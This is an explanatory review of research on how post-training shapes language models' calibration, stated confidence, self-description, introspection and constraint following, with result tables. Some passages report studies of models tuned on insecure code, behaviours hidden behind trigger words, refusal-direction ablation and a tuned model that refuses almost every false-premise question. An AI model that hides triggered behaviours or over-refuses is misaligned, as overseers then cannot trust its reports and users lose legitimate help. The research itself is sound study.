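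Supervised tuning can repair calibration. *Know When You're Wrong* (2026) reports this for Qwen3-4B-Instruct, whose developers had finished its training with reinforcement learning. The study gave copies of the model further supervised tuning, reinforcement learning or DPO on identical data, and it recommends supervised tuning when reliable confidence is essential. The data covered all seven test tasks and included versions in which the model judges its own answers, so the model had direct practice at this skill, which ordinary instruction data rarely provide.

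The later stages don't harm every kind of confidence either. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) finds that a model trained with reinforcement learning gives poor confidence estimates before it reasons, but after it finishes reasoning, its estimates are the most useful of any model compared.

### Released assistants

The evidence from released assistants is more consistent, though it covers post-training as a whole rather than instruction tuning alone. *Does Alignment Tuning Really Break LLMs' Internal Confidence?* (2024) found at first that alignment training didn't always harm calibration, but under stricter analysis it consistently did.

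In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) tested whether the chat template caused instruct models' poor calibration. Earlier studies had tested these models only with the template, and a model tuned to begin with "Certainly" or "Sure" might give odd probabilities when it has to begin with a letter. The team compared six base models with their instruct versions on MMLU. They ran the instruct versions both with the template and with the base model's plain prompt. The table gives the calibration error in percentage points.

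| Model | Base | Instruct, plain prompt | Instruct, chat template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 6.6 | 11.8 | 16.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.7 | 8.0 | 10.9 |
| Qwen3 4B | 4.3 | 24.0 | 24.2 |
| Qwen3 30B | 4.0 | 11.3 | 13.7 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.2 | 38.4 | 42.1 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 10.3 | 22.3 | 24.5 |

With the plain prompt, the instruct models were on average 3.7 points more accurate than the base models, but their calibration error was 13.1 points higher. Using the template raised accuracy by another 1.1 points and calibration error by another 2.7. Most of the increase in calibration error therefore comes from the changed weights. The increase varied widely between models, from about 2 points for the larger Llama to 32 for the smaller Gemma.

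### When the model says how sure it is

People who use a chatbot don't see token probabilities. They see what the model writes, and might ask it for a percentage. Proskurina, Kumar and Komolafe (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, compared the two kinds of confidence in three pairs of base and instruct models. They took each model's most probable answer to a multiple-choice question, then asked the model for the probability that this answer was correct. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, with the base model before the slash and the instruct model after it:

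| Test | Accuracy | Stated confidence | ECE of stated confidence | ECE of answer probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 82.2% / 82.2% | 49.2% / 90.4% | 33.0 / 8.5 | 8.0 / 8.5 |
| CommonsenseQA | 70.8% / 75.9% | 46.8% / 91.1% | 24.0 / 15.9 | 7.7 / 11.5 |
| MMLU | 64.1% / 68.4% | 48.2% / 91.8% | 16.6 / 23.7 | 0.5 / 5.9 |

On ARC-Easy, stated confidence became much better calibrated after instruction tuning. The base model stated 49% confidence in answers that were right 82% of the time. The instruct model's stated confidence was 41 points higher with the same accuracy, which made it only about 8 points too confident. Across all three models and three tests, stated confidence became better calibrated in six of the nine cases, while answer probabilities became worse calibrated in all nine.

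The improvement is less impressive than it looks, because neither model's average confidence followed the difficulty of the test. The instruct model's average stated confidence was 90% to 92% on every test, although its accuracy ranged from 68% to 82%. The base model's average confidence was 47% to 49%. Post-training seems to have changed the default stated confidence from about 50% to about 90%, which happens to be closer to the model's accuracy when the questions are easy. Mistral-7B's instruct version showed the same pattern, averaging 92% to 94% confidence on tests where its accuracy ranged from 60% to 83%.

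A model that habitually states high confidence will score well or badly depending on how often the answers it rates are correct. This can explain why Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that stated percentages got worse in all six of their pairs, in apparent conflict with Proskurina and colleagues. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues asked each model about all four options in turn, three of which are always wrong. A model that always gave 90% would be off by 65 points on their test, while one that always gave 50% would be off by 25. Proskurina and colleagues asked only about the model's preferred answer, which is usually right.

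### Confidence in its own answers

The chat template also lets researchers change who appears to have given an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed models a question and one of its answer options, placing the option in either the assistant's turn or the user's, and asked how likely that option was to be correct.

The models were more confident in the answer when it was presented as their own. The average difference was 16 points when the team measured the probability of the word "true", 18 when it asked for a percentage, and 27 when it offered a scale from "very low" to "very high". (For percentages, the question's wording also changed slightly, from "your answer" to "the answer".) The proprietary GPT-5.2 showed the same bias, with differences of 8, 11 and 22 points. Sycophancy, the tendency to agree with the user, would have had the opposite effect.

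Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues put each of the four options in the assistant's turn themselves, including ones the model would never have chosen. The model's confidence in the four added up to between 198% and 315% on average, depending on the method. With the options in the user's turn, the total was still 135% to 243%. They suggest that the model is more confident in an answer because it appears to have given that answer itself. In training data, the text after the assistant's marker is nearly always a good response, so a model could easily learn to assign high confidence to whatever appears there.

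The team recommends presenting a model's answer as the user's before asking the model how confident it is in that answer. This lowers the calibration error considerably and takes no extra work. But the models' confidence didn't clearly separate right options from wrong ones, whether the answer was presented as the user's or the model's own, and any change that makes an overconfident model less confident will improve its calibration.

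### Can examples teach a model to admit ignorance?

Zhang, Diao and colleagues argue in *R-Tuning* (2023) that training a model on answers it doesn't know teaches it to guess. If they are right, the obvious remedy is to add examples in which the assistant says "I don't know".

It is difficult to choose which questions a model should be trained to answer with "I don't know", because the right set can differ between models. The Google model that Gekhman and colleagues tested couldn't give Benedict's location, so "I don't know" would be an honest target for it. Another model may have learned in pretraining that Benedict is in Hubbard County, and the same example would train that model to withhold an answer it could give.

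R-Tuning avoids this by building the examples from the model's own mistakes:

1. The base model answers every question in an ordinary training set.
2. A program compares its answers with the correct ones and splits the questions into those it got right and those it got wrong.
3. Each training example contains the question, the correct answer and a follow-up asking whether the model is sure. It ends with "I am sure" for questions the model got right and "I am unsure" for the others.
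4. The model then goes through normal supervised tuning on these examples.

One attempt per question is a crude test, since a lucky guess counts as knowledge. The examples also still include correct answers that the model didn't know, and training on unknown facts can cause errors. A variant of the method replaces those answers with an expression of uncertainty. *Do Retrieval Augmented Language Models Know When They Don't Know?* (2025) describes R-Tuning as widely adopted, in a version that uses "I don't know" as the target. The models in that study also receive documents, so the right target depends on both the documents and the model's memory.

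Zhang and colleagues tuned three base models on half the subjects in a dataset and tested them on both halves. They scored the models by average precision, which is high when a model's confident answers are mostly right and its wrong answers have low confidence. The table gives the score after R-Tuning, then after ordinary tuning on the same questions. ParaRel is a set of factual questions.

| Base model | ParaRel, same subjects | ParaRel, new subjects | MMLU, same subjects | MMLU, new subjects |
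|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenLLaMA-3B | 93.2 / 92.9 | 69.4 / 68.4 | 25.0 / 24.2 | 24.8 / 26.1 |
| LLaMA-7B | 93.6 / 93.3 | 74.6 / 78.1 | 59.1 / 58.2 | 68.7 / 66.4 |
| LLaMA-13B | 94.4 / 94.0 | 77.3 / 64.1 | 68.9 / 51.9 | 77.4 / 67.4 |

The R-Tuning paper calls admitting ignorance a "meta-skill" that carries over to other tasks. These results support that claim for the largest model, which gained 13 and 10 points on new subjects, but the two smaller models gained little or lost ground. Average precision also rises when a model gets more answers right, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean that its confidence is more reliable. The evidence for transfer is somewhat stronger when training is broader. After tuning on a mixture of five datasets, the R-Tuning models also beat ordinarily tuned ones on a sixth they hadn't seen.

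R-Tuning had its largest effect on questions that have no answer. After R-Tuning, LLaMA-13B refused 96% of questions with a false premise, compared with 6% after ordinary tuning and 24% before any tuning, even though the prompt for the other two versions allowed refusal. This is strong evidence that training pairs can teach a model to refuse, but weaker evidence that they teach it to judge when to refuse, because a model that refused every question would score 100%.

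R-Tuning can also work without an answer key. In this version, the model answers each question ten times, and the half with the least consistent answers is labeled "I am unsure". This version beat standard R-Tuning in all six comparisons on ParaRel, but in only two of six on MMLU. One drawback is that it marks half the questions as uncertain however much the model knows.

A choice between "sure" and "unsure" is also coarse. In *Uncertainty Distillation*, Hager, Mueller and colleagues (2025) teach a model to express confidence on a five-level scale. They sample 100 answers to each question and count how often each meaning appears. An answer that appears 90 times isn't necessarily right 90% of the time, so they use the correct answers to convert these counts into realistic probabilities. They then label each answer, from "very low confidence" to "very high confidence", and use the questions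 and labelled answers for supervised training.

On MMLU, this training raised the AUROC of the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 instruct model's stated confidence from 0.55, hardly better than chance, to 0.74. The answers it was most confident about were right 76% of the time, compared with 65% when the model without this training was asked for its confidence. But its overall accuracy fell from 61% to 53%. Hager and colleagues call the loss of accuracy small, which understates this 8-point drop. On a test about social situations, accuracy fell by only 3 points and AUROC rose from 0.55 to 0.78.

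More recent methods reward calibration directly. With supervised pairs, the developer has to work out the right level of confidence in advance, and the model's knowledge may shift during training. In reinforcement learning, a program can compare the model's stated confidence with its current results. *CALIBER* (2026) asks for confidence both before and after the model reasons and rewards each separately, along with the correctness of the answer. The estimates made before reasoning tended to collapse to a few values unless the model trained on them first. This approach still begins with some supervised tuning, which helps the model learn to state its confidence in the required format.

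### Current models

Leading assistants now differ widely in how often they guess. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of hard factual questions. As Artificial Analysis (2025) explained at the launch, the test penalises a wrong answer more than an admission of ignorance. The firm also reports a "hallucination rate", which is the share of the questions a model failed to answer correctly on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining. These figures come from its reports *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (October 2026) and *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026):

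| Model | Reasoning effort | Share guessed |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | Maximum | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Maximum | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | High | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | High | 4% |

The rate doesn't measure how often a model is wrong overall. If a model answers 79 of 100 questions correctly and guesses wrong on half of the rest, it gives 10 or 11 wrong answers. A model that answers only 10 correctly and guesses wrong on 11% of the rest gives about the same number, but is far less useful.

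These systems differ in their pretraining data, size and every stage of post-training, so the gap between 4% and 59% isn't evidence about the effect of instruction tuning. It does show that a capable assistant doesn't have to guess often. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had a rate of 88% in November 2025, on an earlier version of the test. The rate also depends on the effort setting. At medium effort, Gemini 4 Carbon guessed on 4% of the questions it couldn't answer, compared with 11% at high effort.

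## Does a tuned model learn about its own behaviour and inner states?

Self-knowledge includes more than confidence in an answer. People also ask chatbots who made them, how they would act in some situation and what is going on inside them. A model can answer such questions correctly in several ways. It may repeat a self-description from its training data. It may have learned a behaviour from examples and be able to name it, even though none of the examples named it. Or its reply may depend on its activations at that moment, in which case changing those activations would change the reply.

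### Repeating a name from the data

Many assistants sometimes identify themselves as another company's assistant. *Who do LLMs self identify as*, a survey on the forum LessWrong, asked 190 models eight short questions, such as "Who are you?", in eight languages, without the hidden instructions that might have supplied a name. About 60% of the models gave a wrong name at least once, although the median model did so in less than 1% of its answers. When the Kimi K2 models from the Chinese lab Moonshot gave a wrong name, it was Claude 95% to 100% of the time, and OLMo's instruct models named ChatGPT just as consistently.

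The usual explanation is that the developers trained these models on the other assistant's answers. The survey doesn't test this, but Olmo 3's public tuning data make it plausible, since they include prompts from WildChat's ChatGPT conversations. Answers written by a model also sometimes mention that a model wrote them. *Picky LLMs and Unreliable RMs* (2025) examined hundreds of GPT-4's answers in a tuning dataset and found phrases such as "an AI" or "a language model" in about 15% of them. A model tuned on such answers would also learn to copy any name in them.

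Chatbot output on the web could have the same effect during pretraining. In December 2024, DeepSeek-V3 called itself ChatGPT in five of eight attempts. Neowin's *DeepSeek-V3 has a problem* attributes this to ChatGPT text in its training data. But Claude models sometimes call themselves Qwen or DeepSeek, and Claude Opus 4.8 gave wrong names only when the question was in Chinese, which copying from one rival doesn't easily explain. The survey suggests that models associate certain contexts, such as Chinese text, with particular assistants.

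Developers can correct the name by adding pairs that state the right one. The model then gives the right name, but for the same reason it gave the wrong one.

### Naming a behaviour that no example described

In *Tell Me About Yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) tuned models on examples of a behaviour without describing it. One dataset contained insecure code, with no statement that it was insecure. When the researchers asked the tuned model about its code, it could answer "The code I write is insecure". Models tuned to prefer risky options described themselves as risk-seeking.

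These self-descriptions can't be copies of sentences in the tuning data, but the tuning didn't have to teach the model what insecure code is. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, suggest that the pretraining data may already have connected such code with people's reports of writing dangerous code. Tuning a model to write insecure code could then also make it more likely to produce similar reports. *Introspection Adapters* (2026), which trains models to report what they have learned, calls this ability unreliable without such training.

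Later work found a simple mechanism that could produce these results. In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) tuned instruct models with a single LoRA adapter of rank 1, the smallest possible, and the models could still describe what they had learned. Adding a *steering vector*, which is one fixed direction, to the activations reproduced nearly all of the effect. The direction was different for different behaviours.

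Suppose tuning on risky choices adds the same direction to the activations whatever the prompt. That direction makes the risky option more likely when the prompt offers two investments, and makes words like "bold" more likely when the prompt asks the model to describe itself. The self-description would then depend on what the model learned, but the model wouldn't have to examine its own behaviour to produce it. If this account is right, self-description should get worse when the behaviour appears only after a trigger, such as a code word, because a question about the behaviour doesn't contain the trigger. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) cites a study that found this decline.

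### A test with instruction data

A model could easily describe a vague trait correctly by luck, and insecure code is unusual training data. In *Me, Myself, and π*, Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026) ran a more direct test with questions from the instruction dataset Dolly. They made up 50 labels and tuned Qwen3-8B to produce an assigned label as the first or second word after each of 500 Dolly questions. They then asked the model "What will my first word likely be?" or the same question about the second word. The training had included no such questions. They allowed only the 50 labels as answers, so a random guess would be right 2% of the time.

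The tuned model predicted its assigned words better than it had before training. Naphade and colleagues conclude that it learned to connect each prompt with its label, and then gave the same label when asked about its answer to that prompt. They call this a "remarkable and rational explanation" of how models come to introspect.

The first half of that reading is probably right, but it undermines the second half. Suppose training pairs the question "Why do cats purr?" with the answer "walnut". Any prompt containing that question will then probably make "walnut" more likely, including a prompt that asks what the model's first word would be. The model could answer correctly without recognising that the prompt is about itself. A useful control would be to ask what word a different model would say, or just to ask for any word from the list. If the answer were still "walnut", it would not depend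 on asking the model about itself.

Restricting the answers to 50 labels makes this explanation even more plausible, because it rules out all other answers. The experiment also took only the questions from Dolly, using arbitrary words as targets instead of helpful responses, and Qwen3-8B had already been trained as an assistant. So the test shows that supervised tuning can carry over to a question about the model's own output, but not that learning to answer ordinary requests teaches a model how it behaves.

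### Predicting itself better than another model can

One way to rule out simple associations is to train a second model on the same data. If both models learn only from the data, they should predict the first model's behaviour about equally well. Binder, Chua and colleagues used this idea in *Looking Inward* (2024). Unlike the studies above, they trained models directly on questions about themselves.

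The researchers might ask a model what the second character of its output would be if it had to complete "Near the summits of Mount". If the model would write "Fuji", the right answer is "u". The model has to answer without first writing out the completion. They also asked models to predict whether their answer would be an even number, or whether they would choose the option that makes more money.

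The researchers trained each model on 30,000 such questions about its own behaviour and tested it on different datasets. GPT-4o's accuracy rose from 32.6%, about what it would get by always giving the most common answer, to 49.4%. They then trained other models on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour.

| Model whose behaviour is predicted | Accuracy when it predicts itself | Accuracy of the other model |
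|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model had the advantage when predicting itself, so greater general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, since GPT-4o's predictions of Llama stopped improving after about 10,000 examples.

In a second experiment, Binder and colleagues took the GPT-4o that had learned to predict its own behaviour and tuned it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which also changed how it answered other questions. This tuning included no questions about the model itself. Its predictions about itself then matched its new behaviour 35.4% of the time and its old behaviour 21.7% of the time, so it wasn't just repeating memorised facts about how it used to behave.

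Binder and colleagues suggest that the model simulates its own answer and then works out the property it was asked about. That would explain why it failed on longer outputs, such as the main character of a story it would write, since it can't compute a whole story before its first word. The model's advantage in predicting itself also disappeared when it had to predict whether it would give in to a hint or a challenge from the user. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's correctly 76.5% of the time. The training didn't consistently improve results on other tests of self-knowledge, except for one that closely resembled the training task.

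### Why privileged access matters

Binder and colleagues say a model introspects only if it knows something about itself better than an equally well-informed outsider could. Philosophers call this *privileged access*. Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025) illustrate the need for this condition in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*. In their example, someone takes a sleeping person's temperature. The person wakes, reads the thermometer and correctly says that they have a fever. The report is accurate, and the fever caused it, but anyone else in the room could have learned this from the thermometer.

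Under one proposed definition, a model introspects when it gets information about its internal state by a process more reliable than any an outsider could use with the same amount of computation or less. Without that advantage, asking the model about itself is no better than asking another model to look at its output.

One experiment tested whether GPT and Gemini models could report their own temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a model picks its words. Each model wrote a sentence and then said whether its temperature was high or low. The models judged by the style of the text, nearly always answering "high" after a request for a "crazy" sentence and "low" after a request for a factual one, whatever the setting. Their accuracy was no better than chance, and no better than that of other models that read the same sentences.

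Song, Mahowald and Hu doubt that Binder and colleagues' comparison is strict enough. GPT-4o may predict Llama badly because the two models differ in training and behaviour, and even thousands of examples of Llama's behaviour might not overcome those differences. A stricter test would compare Llama with a nearly identical model. If that model predicted Llama as well as Llama predicted itself, Llama's advantage over GPT-4o would come from similarity rather than from special access to itself.

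Their own study compared 21 open models from four families, including OLMo 2 models that differed only in their random starting weights. They measured each model's knowledge of grammar in two ways. Given a pair such as "The keys are here" and "The keys is here", they compared the probabilities that the model gives to the sentences:

direct preference = log p(sentence 1) − log p(sentence 2)

They also asked which sentence was better English, and compared the probabilities of the two possible replies:

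stated preference = log p("1" | question) − log p("2" | question)

They swapped the order of the sentences and averaged the results, so that a habit of answering "1" wouldn't bias them. If a model can access its own knowledge, its stated preferences should match its own direct preferences more closely than those of a similar model.

On 294 sentence pairs on which the models disagreed, a model's stated preferences matched its own probabilities no better than they matched those of a near-twin, a model from the same family, or its base or instruct counterpart. The match was significantly worse only for unrelated models. A second experiment, on choosing the next word in a text, gave the same result. The models usually chose the correct sentence, so they understood the questions well enough.

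The comparison with a near-twin is a hard test of introspection, because when two models have almost the same probabilities, even perfect access to one set would give little advantage. The low correlations are stronger evidence against introspection. Even within a single model, the correlation between stated and direct preferences never exceeded 0.25, which is very low for a model that is supposedly reading off its own preferences.

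Binder and colleagues also found that models predicted themselves badly before training, so these results don't refute their work. The missing test is their experiment with a nearly identical model as the rival predictor. Naphade and colleagues found that untrained models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did on average (p = 0.02), but they didn't control for similarity between models.

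### Putting a concept into the activations

Another approach is to change a model's inner state and see whether its report changes with it. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, did this with a method called *concept injection*. To find a direction for "bread", Lindsey computed

direction = activations for "Tell me about bread" − average activations for the same request with other words

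Lindsey then tells the model that researchers may put a thought into its activations, and asks whether it detects one. Some trials add the direction at one layer, and others add nothing. A response counts as a success only if it reports detecting something before it mentions the concept, and then names the concept correctly. If the concept came first, the model could infer the added thought from a word it had just written, such as "bread".

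Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials at the best injection layer and strength. In 100 trials with no injection, none of the released Claude models claimed to detect a thought. Injecting the same directions didn't make Opus 4.1 say "yes" more often to unrelated questions, so the injections weren't simply making it more likely to agree.

Most trials still failed. In some failures, the concept clearly affected the model's wording even though the model didn't report it. After an injection of "ocean", for example, one model replied, "I don't detect an injected thought. The ocean remains calm and undisturbed." When Opus 4.1 succeeded, it often added details about how the thought felt, and Lindsey warns that it may have made these up.

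In another experiment, Lindsey put an out-of-place word such as "bread" at the start of the model's answer and asked whether the model had meant to say it. Opus 4.1 normally called it an accident. When Lindsey also injected "bread" into the activations before the word, the model accepted it as intentional. This suggests that the model was comparing the word with its earlier activations, not only checking whether the word made sense in the conversation.

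*Latent Introspection* (2026) replicated the basic finding in an open 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The signal was stronger in the middle layers than at the output, so a model may contain more information about the injection than its answers show.

### Which stage of training makes the difference?

In Lindsey's tests, no base model reported injected concepts more often than it gave false alarms. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) traces the improvement in tuned models to the DPO stage of training, using the public checkpoints of OLMo-3.1-32B. The base model and the SFT-only checkpoint often claimed to detect a concept whether or not one had been injected. The DPO checkpoint was the first to give almost no false alarms while still detecting some injections.

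The team then trained the SFT-only checkpoint further on 5,000 preference pairs, using either DPO or supervised tuning on only the better response in each pair. The table shows the detection rate minus the false-alarm rate, in percentage points.

| Model | Detections minus false alarms |
|---|---|
| SFT-only checkpoint | −11.5 |
| After further supervised tuning on the better responses | −13.5 |
| After DPO on the pairs | +14.4 |
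| After DPO with the preferences reversed | −21.8 |
| Base model after DPO, with no supervised tuning | +8.4 |

This is the closest thing to a direct test of whether ordinary instruction pairs help a model report a present inner state, and they didn't help. Training the model to copy the better responses made it more likely to claim it detected thoughts when there were none, while DPO on the same data made this less likely. DPO also worked without any supervised tuning first. Preference pairs from any one subject area produced at least some improvement, so the choice of subject mattered little.

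The team found a mechanism in Gemma 3 27B that may explain part of this. By default, some features in the later layers push the model to answer "no" when asked whether it detects an injected thought. An injection activates earlier features that switch the later ones off. The base model lacks this mechanism. It's still unclear why learning from contrasts between responses creates it but copying good responses doesn't.

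The effect is also small in OLMo, where the developers' own DPO checkpoint detected and correctly named an injected concept in only 3.5% of trials. Post-training may also hide some of the ability. The team suspected that refusal training also teaches models to deny having thoughts. When they removed the refusal direction from the instruct version of Gemma 3 27B, detections rose from 10.8% to 63.8% and false alarms from 0% to 7.3%.

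Base models can do well on an easier task. In *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection*, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues (2026) had Olmo 3 32B read nine numbered sentences, changed its activations during one of them, and then asked it which sentence that was. Guessing would be right 11.1% of the time. The released base model was right 89.6% of the time with a strong change at the first layer, but only 37.7% of the time with a change at a slightly later layer.

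The model can therefore report something about its activations without post-training. It may still need instruction data, because the released base model had already seen millions of instructions in mid-training. Rubin and colleagues also found that a simple classifier could identify the altered sentence from the model's activations 98.3% of the time very early in pretraining, when the model itself was still guessing. The classifier did better than chance even on a network with random weights. The change is therefore easy to detect in the activations, and a model that learns to report it may be unable to report anything else about how it works.

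### Learning to report preferences from decisions alone

Supervised training can produce accurate self-reports in another setting. Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tuned Qwen3-32B to make choices for 100 fictional characters. Gregor Samsa, for example, might choose between two washing machines that differ in price, noise and three other features. Each character has hidden weights for the five features, and the training examples contain only the two options and the letter of the right one.

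In a separate conversation, the researchers asked the model how much weight it gave each feature. They compared its stated weights with those they had inferred from its choices. The table shows the correlations at two points in training.

| Checkpoint | Choices against the hidden weights | Stated weights against the choices |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 3,000 | 0.92 | 0.83 |

The model learned to choose well long before it could say what its choices were based on. Its training included no self-reports, and the hidden weights were random, so it couldn't have worked them out from common sense about washing machines.

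To find out what had changed, Atkinson and colleagues removed parts of the added weights layer by layer. In the later checkpoint, the preferences depended on layers five or six places closer to the input. The researchers suspect that the preferences now arose early enough for the model to put them into words with machinery it already had. Smaller Qwen3 models never learned to report their preferences accurately when the team trained all their layers. But the 14-billion-parameter model did much better when the team trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 of its 40 layers, which supports this explanation.

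They also tested whether the choices and the reports had a shared cause. They built 32 pairs of models that chose equally well, but only one model in each pair reported on itself accurately. In the accurate models, the same parts of the added weights tended to matter for both tasks, with an average similarity of 0.34, compared with 0.08 in the inaccurate models. This suggests that accurate reports often draw on the same stored preferences as the choices, which matching answers alone couldn't show. But the two groups overlapped, so the measure can't show whether a particular model's report is trustworthy.

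The training was purely supervised and contained no examples about the model itself, but it differed greatly from ordinary instruction tuning. It started from a model already trained as an assistant, used a single letter as every target, and repeated the same 100 sets of preferences. Nobody seems to have shown that training on a general mixture of requests and good responses gives a model similar knowledge of its own behaviour.

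## Does a tuned model learn to keep track of constraints?

People usually attach requirements to a request. They may want a summary in under 50 words, without jargon, and ending with a question for the reader. Each of these is a *constraint*, a requirement on the output beyond the task itself, and the model has to respect all of them throughout its response. Instruction tuning partly teaches models to do this. Models trained on full instruction-response pairs meet more constraints than models trained on responses alone, and adding examples with precise constraints raises scores on the IFEval benchmark. But models tuned this way do badly on kinds of constraint they weren't trained on, and the largest measured improvements have come from reinforcement learning.

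### One broken rule barely changes the loss

Suppose an instruction asks for a description of a kettle without the word "cheap", and the 200-token target response calls the kettle "affordable". At that word, a hypothetical model gives "affordable" a probability of 40% and "cheap" 30%, so it would break the rule there about three times in ten. If training changes these probabilities to 70% and zero, the loss on that token falls from 0.92 to 0.36, but the average loss over the whole response falls by only 0.003.

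Length limits are harder to learn because no single token breaks them. A 48-word target satisfies "under 50 words" but doesn't show that 51 words would have been wrong. During training the model also reads the target's earlier words instead of its own, so it never has to cut short a draft that is running long. With enough examples, a model can still learn such a rule, because the limit in the instruction helps it predict where the response ends. But the loss puts little weight on the rule compared with everything else the model could learn from the same text.

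The target responses used in tuning may also break constraints. In *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following*, Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues (2025) had five models respond to requests with up to five constraints each. Qwen-72B met every constraint in 26% of its responses, Llama-3.1-405B in 21%, the 70-billion-parameter Tulu 3 in 15%, and the other two models in 10% and 6%. A developer who used these responses for supervised tuning without checking them would mostly be training the model on examples that break at least one constraint.

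### Several constraints at once

A model can be fairly reliable on each constraint and still fail most requests that have many. If it meets each one with probability p, independently of the others, it meets all n of them with probability pⁿ:

| Chance of meeting each constraint | Two constraints | Three | Five | Ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 64% | 51% | 33% | 11% |
| 90% | 81% | 73% | 59% | 35% |
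| 95% | 90% | 86% | 77% | 60% |
| 99% | 98% | 97% | 95% | 90% |

To satisfy five constraints together 90% of the time, the model would have to meet each one about 98% of the time.

Real constraints aren't fully independent. A limit of 50 words, for example, makes it harder to include seven keywords. But the simple calculation still fits the results from the five models surprisingly well. Of the responses that met every constraint, 54% had only one to meet and 2% had five. If each number of constraints from one to five were equally common, and the models met each constraint 45% of the time, the calculation would predict 56% and 2%. It would also predict that 16% of all responses are fully correct, which matches the average for the five models.

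The match depends on the assumption about how common each kind of request was, so it may be partly luck. But it suggests that these models failed long lists of constraints mainly because they were unreliable on each one, and that handling several at once added little difficulty.

### Constraints the model has not practised

IFEval has only 25 kinds of constraint, and developers know what they are. Pyatkin and colleagues note that Nvidia's technical report for its Nemotron-4 340B model describes generating training data from IFEval's list. Some models with only 2 billion parameters now score above 80%. A high score could therefore mean that a model has learned to follow constraints in general, or only these 25.

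To separate the two, the team built *IFBench*, which has 300 prompts and 58 new kinds of constraint. One constraint requires two statements for every question, another requires every Nth word to be in French, and a third requires every standard punctuation mark, including the interrobang (?!). The team added one or two constraints to each of a set of real, unreleased user requests from WildChat, and people checked that the constraints suited the requests. As in IFEval, a program marks the responses.

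Tulu 3 is a useful test case because its developers published a checkpoint from each stage of training. The table gives scores for the 8-billion-parameter version. The last row gives scores for the DPO checkpoint after Pyatkin and colleagues trained it with reinforcement learning on constraints alone.

| Model | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval 2 | GSM8K (school maths) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised tuning | 72.8 | 20.7 | 12.4 | 76.2 |
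| After DPO | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 | 84.3 |
| Released Tulu 3 | 82.4 | 28.9 | 34.5 | 87.6 |
| DPO checkpoint after RLVR on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 | 83.2 |

After supervised tuning, the model met nearly three quarters of the familiar requirements but only about a fifth of the new ones. Preference tuning added 8 points on IFEval and 5 on IFBench. (The paper's introduction gives the last IFBench score as 45.9, but its tables give 44.6.)

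Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models have overfitted to IFEval's constraints. The gap between scores on IFEval and IFBench doesn't prove this, because they also chose IFBench's constraints to be difficult. A model that had never been trained on any constraint would probably avoid commas more reliably than it would write every fifth word in French. The training experiments are better evidence, because they change what the model is trained on while keeping the tests the same.

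### Training with a checking program

For these experiments, the team wrote 29 more kinds of constraint, called IFTrain, that overlap with neither benchmark. They attached constraints from IFTrain and IFEval to requests from Tulu 3's tuning data, usually making 60,000 to 100,000 prompts. The training method was GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning:

1. The model writes 16 responses to a prompt.
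2. A program checks every constraint in each response and adds up the rewards.
3. Training makes responses that scored above the group's average more likely, and those that scored below it less likely.

Suppose a prompt has five constraints, and four responses meet 5, 4, 4 and 3 of them. The average is 4, so training makes the first response more likely and the last less likely, even if their wording is similar. In supervised tuning, the difference between those two responses might be only a handful of tokens among hundreds.

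Models trained on up to five or six constraints per prompt did better than those trained on up to three, even though IFEval's prompts have at most three constraints and IFBench's at most two. On IFBench, success with constraints about particular words rose from 7% to 48%, and success with constraints on sentences rose from 13% to 37%. Success with counting constraints rose less, from 45% to 53%.

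The team also tested how well a model followed a constraint it had practised when the numbers changed. In one run, the model trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and was tested on limits of 1 to 20, with the numbers in other constraints changed in the same way. This consistently gave lower IFEval scores than training on the test's own range. Training on a wider range that included the test's numbers did as well as training on the test's range, and often better. So the model had partly learned to handle particular numbers, and training on more varied numbers reduced the problem, as variety did for JSON schemas and string-rewriting rules.

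In another set of runs, the team left out one of IFEval's categories at a time. Leaving out length limits or keywords lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out capitalisation or formatting rules hardly mattered. This may be because the model had more left to learn about length and keywords. Before this training, it already met 94% of the formatting rules and 83% of the capitalisation rules, compared with 79% for keywords and 69% for length. The result may therefore not show that formatting skills carry over from other constraints and counting skills don't.

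Part of the improvement comes from the method and part from the data. To compare methods, the team trained with either DPO or GRPO on the same prompts:

| Starting checkpoint | IFEval, DPO | IFEval, GRPO | IFBench, DPO | IFBench, GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| After supervised tuning | 76.9 | 85.8 | 25.2 | 28.6 |
| After supervised tuning and DPO | 79.7 | 89.7 | 29.3 | 30.6 |

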